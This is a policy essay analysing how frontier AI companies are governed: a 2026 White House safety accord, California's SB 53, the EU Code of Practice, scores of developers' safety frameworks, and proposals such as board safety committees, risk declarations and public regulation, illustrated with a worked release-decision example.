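The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division signed the accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The accord has four layers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026):

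1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The accord doesn't set a threshold for how much harm counts. It also had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed some with the administration. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors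 have no deadline for finishing their work.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but he announced no means of enforcing it. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. The accord has moved quickly, with the first commitments due three months after the signing.

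Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a demanding evaluator while another hired the firm that helped design its controls, and both would have kept their promise. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments, so she has a commercial interest in stricter standards, but her criticism is fair.

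The accord also does not specify which directors count as independent. OpenAI's existing safety committee belongs to its foundation, so the company may need a second committee.

| | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice, with the AI Act | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | Large frontier developers | Developers of the most capable models sold in the EU | Six companies, by their own promise |
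| What must the board do? | Receive staff reports each quarter | Oversee the risks through a committee, unless another body does | Oversee controls and audits through an independent committee |
| What do outsiders learn? | The framework, and a report on each new model | Little, since most reports go to the AI Office | A timetable for controls |
| Who can enforce? | California's attorney general | The European Commission | Nobody |

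### How large a penalty would have to be

In the release example, $1 billion of extra safeguards would lower the company's average result by $0.6 billion. A penalty changes the board's choice only if it adds at least $0.6 billion, on average, to the cost of rejecting the safeguards.

A single $1 million fine under SB 53 would be 600 times too small. The attorney general might not be able to impose even that, because a company can release a model with a 0.1% chance of disaster as long as its own framework allows it. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the company could not call the danger negligible if its staff all believed otherwise. But it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A board with one estimate of 0.02% and another of 0.5% might publish the lower one and rely on that exemption.

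European penalties could be large enough to change the board's decision. Suppose the company has annual sales of $50 billion, which makes the maximum fine $1.5 billion. If rejecting the safeguards carried more than a 40% chance of that fine, the board would do better to buy them. Alternatively, suppose Europe accounts for $1 billion of the model's $5 billion gain, and the Commission would have the model withdrawn there if it lacked the safeguards. Losing the European gain would then cost more than the safeguards.

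The company could still release the model everywhere else. Europeans would be hardly any safer, because a pathogen made with the model's help in another country could spread to them. And the Commission would first have to disagree with the company's view of acceptable risk, using evidence largely from the company.

### What the developers' frameworks commit them to

SB 53 and the EU Code both rely on frameworks that the companies write themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scores the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 weighted criteria. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, based the criteria on established practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they recorded a score, the supporting quotations and a suggested improvement.

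Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted, for each criterion, the best practice found among the 12.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
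| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is widest for governance, which the study divides into decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board-level oversight, risk culture and transparency. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. A bank, for example, would be expected to have an executive risk officer and internal audit, but few of the AI companies had borrowed such practices. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in any detail, scoring 75% on that criterion. Cohere, Microsoft and G42, a developer from Abu Dhabi, scored 25% each, and the median was zero. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

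All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how they would measure it. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who made the final decision or held a veto. Several companies measured their risk relative to competitors, so if one lowered its standards, the others could follow.

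These scores apply to documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework. They also depend partly on judgment, and the benchmark comes from earlier work by one of the study's authors. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

Vague wording in a company's framework matters more now that SB 53 is in force. Stelling and colleagues note that the law allows fines when a company violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. It is much harder to violate a framework that says the company "may consider" stopping training than one that promises to stop at a measurable threshold. The law therefore gives a cautious legal department a reason to keep the framework vague.

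### A safety committee required by company law

Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a board-level AI safety committee. They want this to replace the conflict-prone structures that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each designed for themselves.

Company law depends on where a company is incorporated. Delaware could impose the committee on OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta, but Washington State would have to pass a law to cover Microsoft, and Texas would have to pass one to cover SpaceX. A company that disliked the requirement could reincorporate in another state, as SpaceX did when it left Delaware for Texas in 2024. Delaware earns a lot from incorporations, so it would hesitate to drive companies away. Lawmakers would also need to define "start-up" carefully, since Anthropic is now listed and xAI belongs to a listed company.

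A committee would make it much harder for a board to overlook the 0.1% chance of disaster, or for management to release the model without telling the directors, but it would not give those directors a reason to turn down $4.5 billion. At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, the founders' votes would decide which directors were available to sit on it. OpenAI's committee gets its power to halt a release from conditions that two attorneys general obtained, so a law would need to include a similar power to have the same effect.

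### A declaration on catastrophic-risk controls

Under Provision 29 of the UK Code, boards declare whether their material controls were effective. A version for AI could fix its main weaknesses:

- The rule would name the controls, such as the security of model weights and the filters against misuse, so a board could not choose easier ones.
- Directors would make the declaration before each major release, and not only for the last day of the financial year.
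- They would disclose serious failures even if the company had since repaired them.
- They would state the remaining chance of disaster, with the range of their experts' estimates.
- An outside assessor would check the declaration.

The Financial Reporting Council could add this to the UK Code, but no frontier developer's parent company reports under it. Hong Kong's exchange could require it of Alibaba, Tencent, Z.AI and MiniMax. California could amend SB 53 to cover more of the American developers, including OpenAI, which is not listed. The accord's signatories could also adopt the declaration as one of their minimum standards, since they will already have auditors.

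In the release example, the directors would have to publish, under their own names, that they estimated a 0.1% chance of a $10 trillion disaster and rejected safeguards that would have cut that chance to 0.02%. They could still go ahead with the release, but the public would know beforehand. If customers, staff or regulators reacted strongly enough to cost the company $0.6 billion, the safeguards would become the better choice for shareholders. Companies might stop making estimates they had to publish, so the rule would have to require the estimates too.

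### Adopting a code through a charter or a safety framework

A Delaware company could also bind itself by writing a governance code, or parts of one, into its certificate of incorporation. Normally the board must propose the change and holders of a majority of the votes must approve it. The founders of Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX have enough votes to approve or block such a change. OpenAI and Anthropic would be the most likely to agree to one, since both already have a public mission in their certificates.

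Adopting King V in full would change little, because a board can follow all its practices and still release the model. A one-sentence rule forbidding the release of any model above a stated level of danger without an independent assessment would do more. Shareholders could go to court if the directors ignored the rule, but they might not want to, and they could later vote to remove it.

SB 53 offers a quicker route to enforcement. A large developer must follow the framework it publishes, including the part on internal governance. If a developer commits in its framework to having its board approve every high-risk release after an independent assessment, California's attorney general could seek a penalty if the board skips the assessment. A public official would be enforcing a governance practice, which doesn't happen under the UK Code or King V. The fine would be small, but a finding that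 the company had broken its own safety rules could harm it in other ways. However, no company has to make this commitment, and the companies most willing to make it are probably the ones that need it least.

### Conditions from exchanges, investors and public buyers

Nasdaq could require the five American developers it lists to have a safety committee or explain why not, but the Securities and Exchange Commission would have to approve the rule. In December 2024, a federal appeals court struck down the commission's approval of a similar Nasdaq rule, which required companies to have diverse directors or explain why they didn't. The court thought the rule had too little to do with the purposes of securities law. A rule about dangers that could bankrupt a company would be more closely connected to protecting investors, but a company might still threaten to move to another exchange.

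Investors have the most influence while a company still needs their money. Funds that plan to buy OpenAI's shares when it lists could first ask for an independent assessment of every high-risk model. Mistral and Moonshot could face similar demands when they next raise money. SoftBank attached conditions to its investment in OpenAI, but they favoured removing the cap on profits. An investor that asks for caution also risks losing its place to a less demanding one.

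Governments buy AI from both listed and private developers, so their purchasing conditions could apply to companies that stock exchange rules can't reach. In the release example, the company would buy the safeguards if public contracts worth more than $0.6 billion in profit depended on them. It would stop the release only if more than $4.5 billion in profit depended on doing so. The American government is the customer most able to offer such sums, but it has instead used its buying power to penalise Anthropic for wanting to restrict how the Pentagon uses its models.

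### Tallarita's case for public regulation

Roberto Tallarita, the Harvard law professor who wrote with Bebchuk on stakeholder governance, thinks none of this can be a long-term answer. In a *Harvard Business Review* article soon after OpenAI's 2023 crisis, summarised by Board Agenda, he argues that a company serious about a social purpose has to restrain both its investors and its executives. He says nobody has yet designed a structure that withstands the profit motive, and that directors need a reason to pursue the social goal as well as independence. He thinks the best hope for private governance is to make safety profitable. If AI becomes uncontrollable, he warns, it will be too late for even the most careful board to "pull the plug".

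Tallarita also wants directors with "cognitive distance", meaning they see the risks differently from the people building the models. He suspects that the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman had too many AI experts, and that the more conventional business people who replaced them may be too close to management in another way. MiniMax's board seems to have too many AI experts, since it includes two of the company's heads of research.

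He concludes that governments must take responsibility for catastrophic risk and that corporate governance helps only "in the transitional phase". The release example supports this conclusion, because no committee or declaration by itself changes what the company stands to gain or lose. A regulator with the power to refuse a release can stop it without persuading the company to give up the money.

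The Trump administration used such a power in June 2026, when it applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and forced the company to remove them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. No governance code could have forced their removal. The White House has since completed a voluntary framework for vetting models before release but has no plans to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The public therefore can't judge whether the government uses its influence well.

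The best reply to Tallarita is that public rules depend on boards able to carry them out. Regulators get much of their information from the companies, and employees run the safeguards every day. Japan's nuclear industry had a regulator in 2008, when TEPCO's executives put off protecting Fukushima. A rule with a clear standard would depend on honest companies too. A discussion draft of a federal law, the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Congress has not passed it, but the definition is easy to apply to the release example:

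| Case | Expected benefits | Expected harm | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model as it stands | $5 billion | $10 billion | No |
| With $1 billion of extra safeguards | $4 billion after their cost | $2 billion | Yes |
| No safeguards, but $6 billion of extra benefit to users | $11 billion | $10 billion | Yes |

Under a rule like this, $4.5 billion could depend on whether the company estimated the chance of disaster at 0.1% or 0.04%, and on how generously it counted the benefits to users. The rule would work much better if the board listened to its safety staff and insisted on seeing the less convenient estimate. If the board didn't, the regulator would need its own experts, with access to the model before release.

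Tallarita could accept most of this reply, since he also wants better boards. The reply supports regulating boards as well as models, for example by making directors answerable for the estimates they submit. But it isn't a reason to wait for boards to improve first, because without a rule that can stop the release, even a board with an honest estimate of 0.1% has a $4.5 billion incentive to go ahead.
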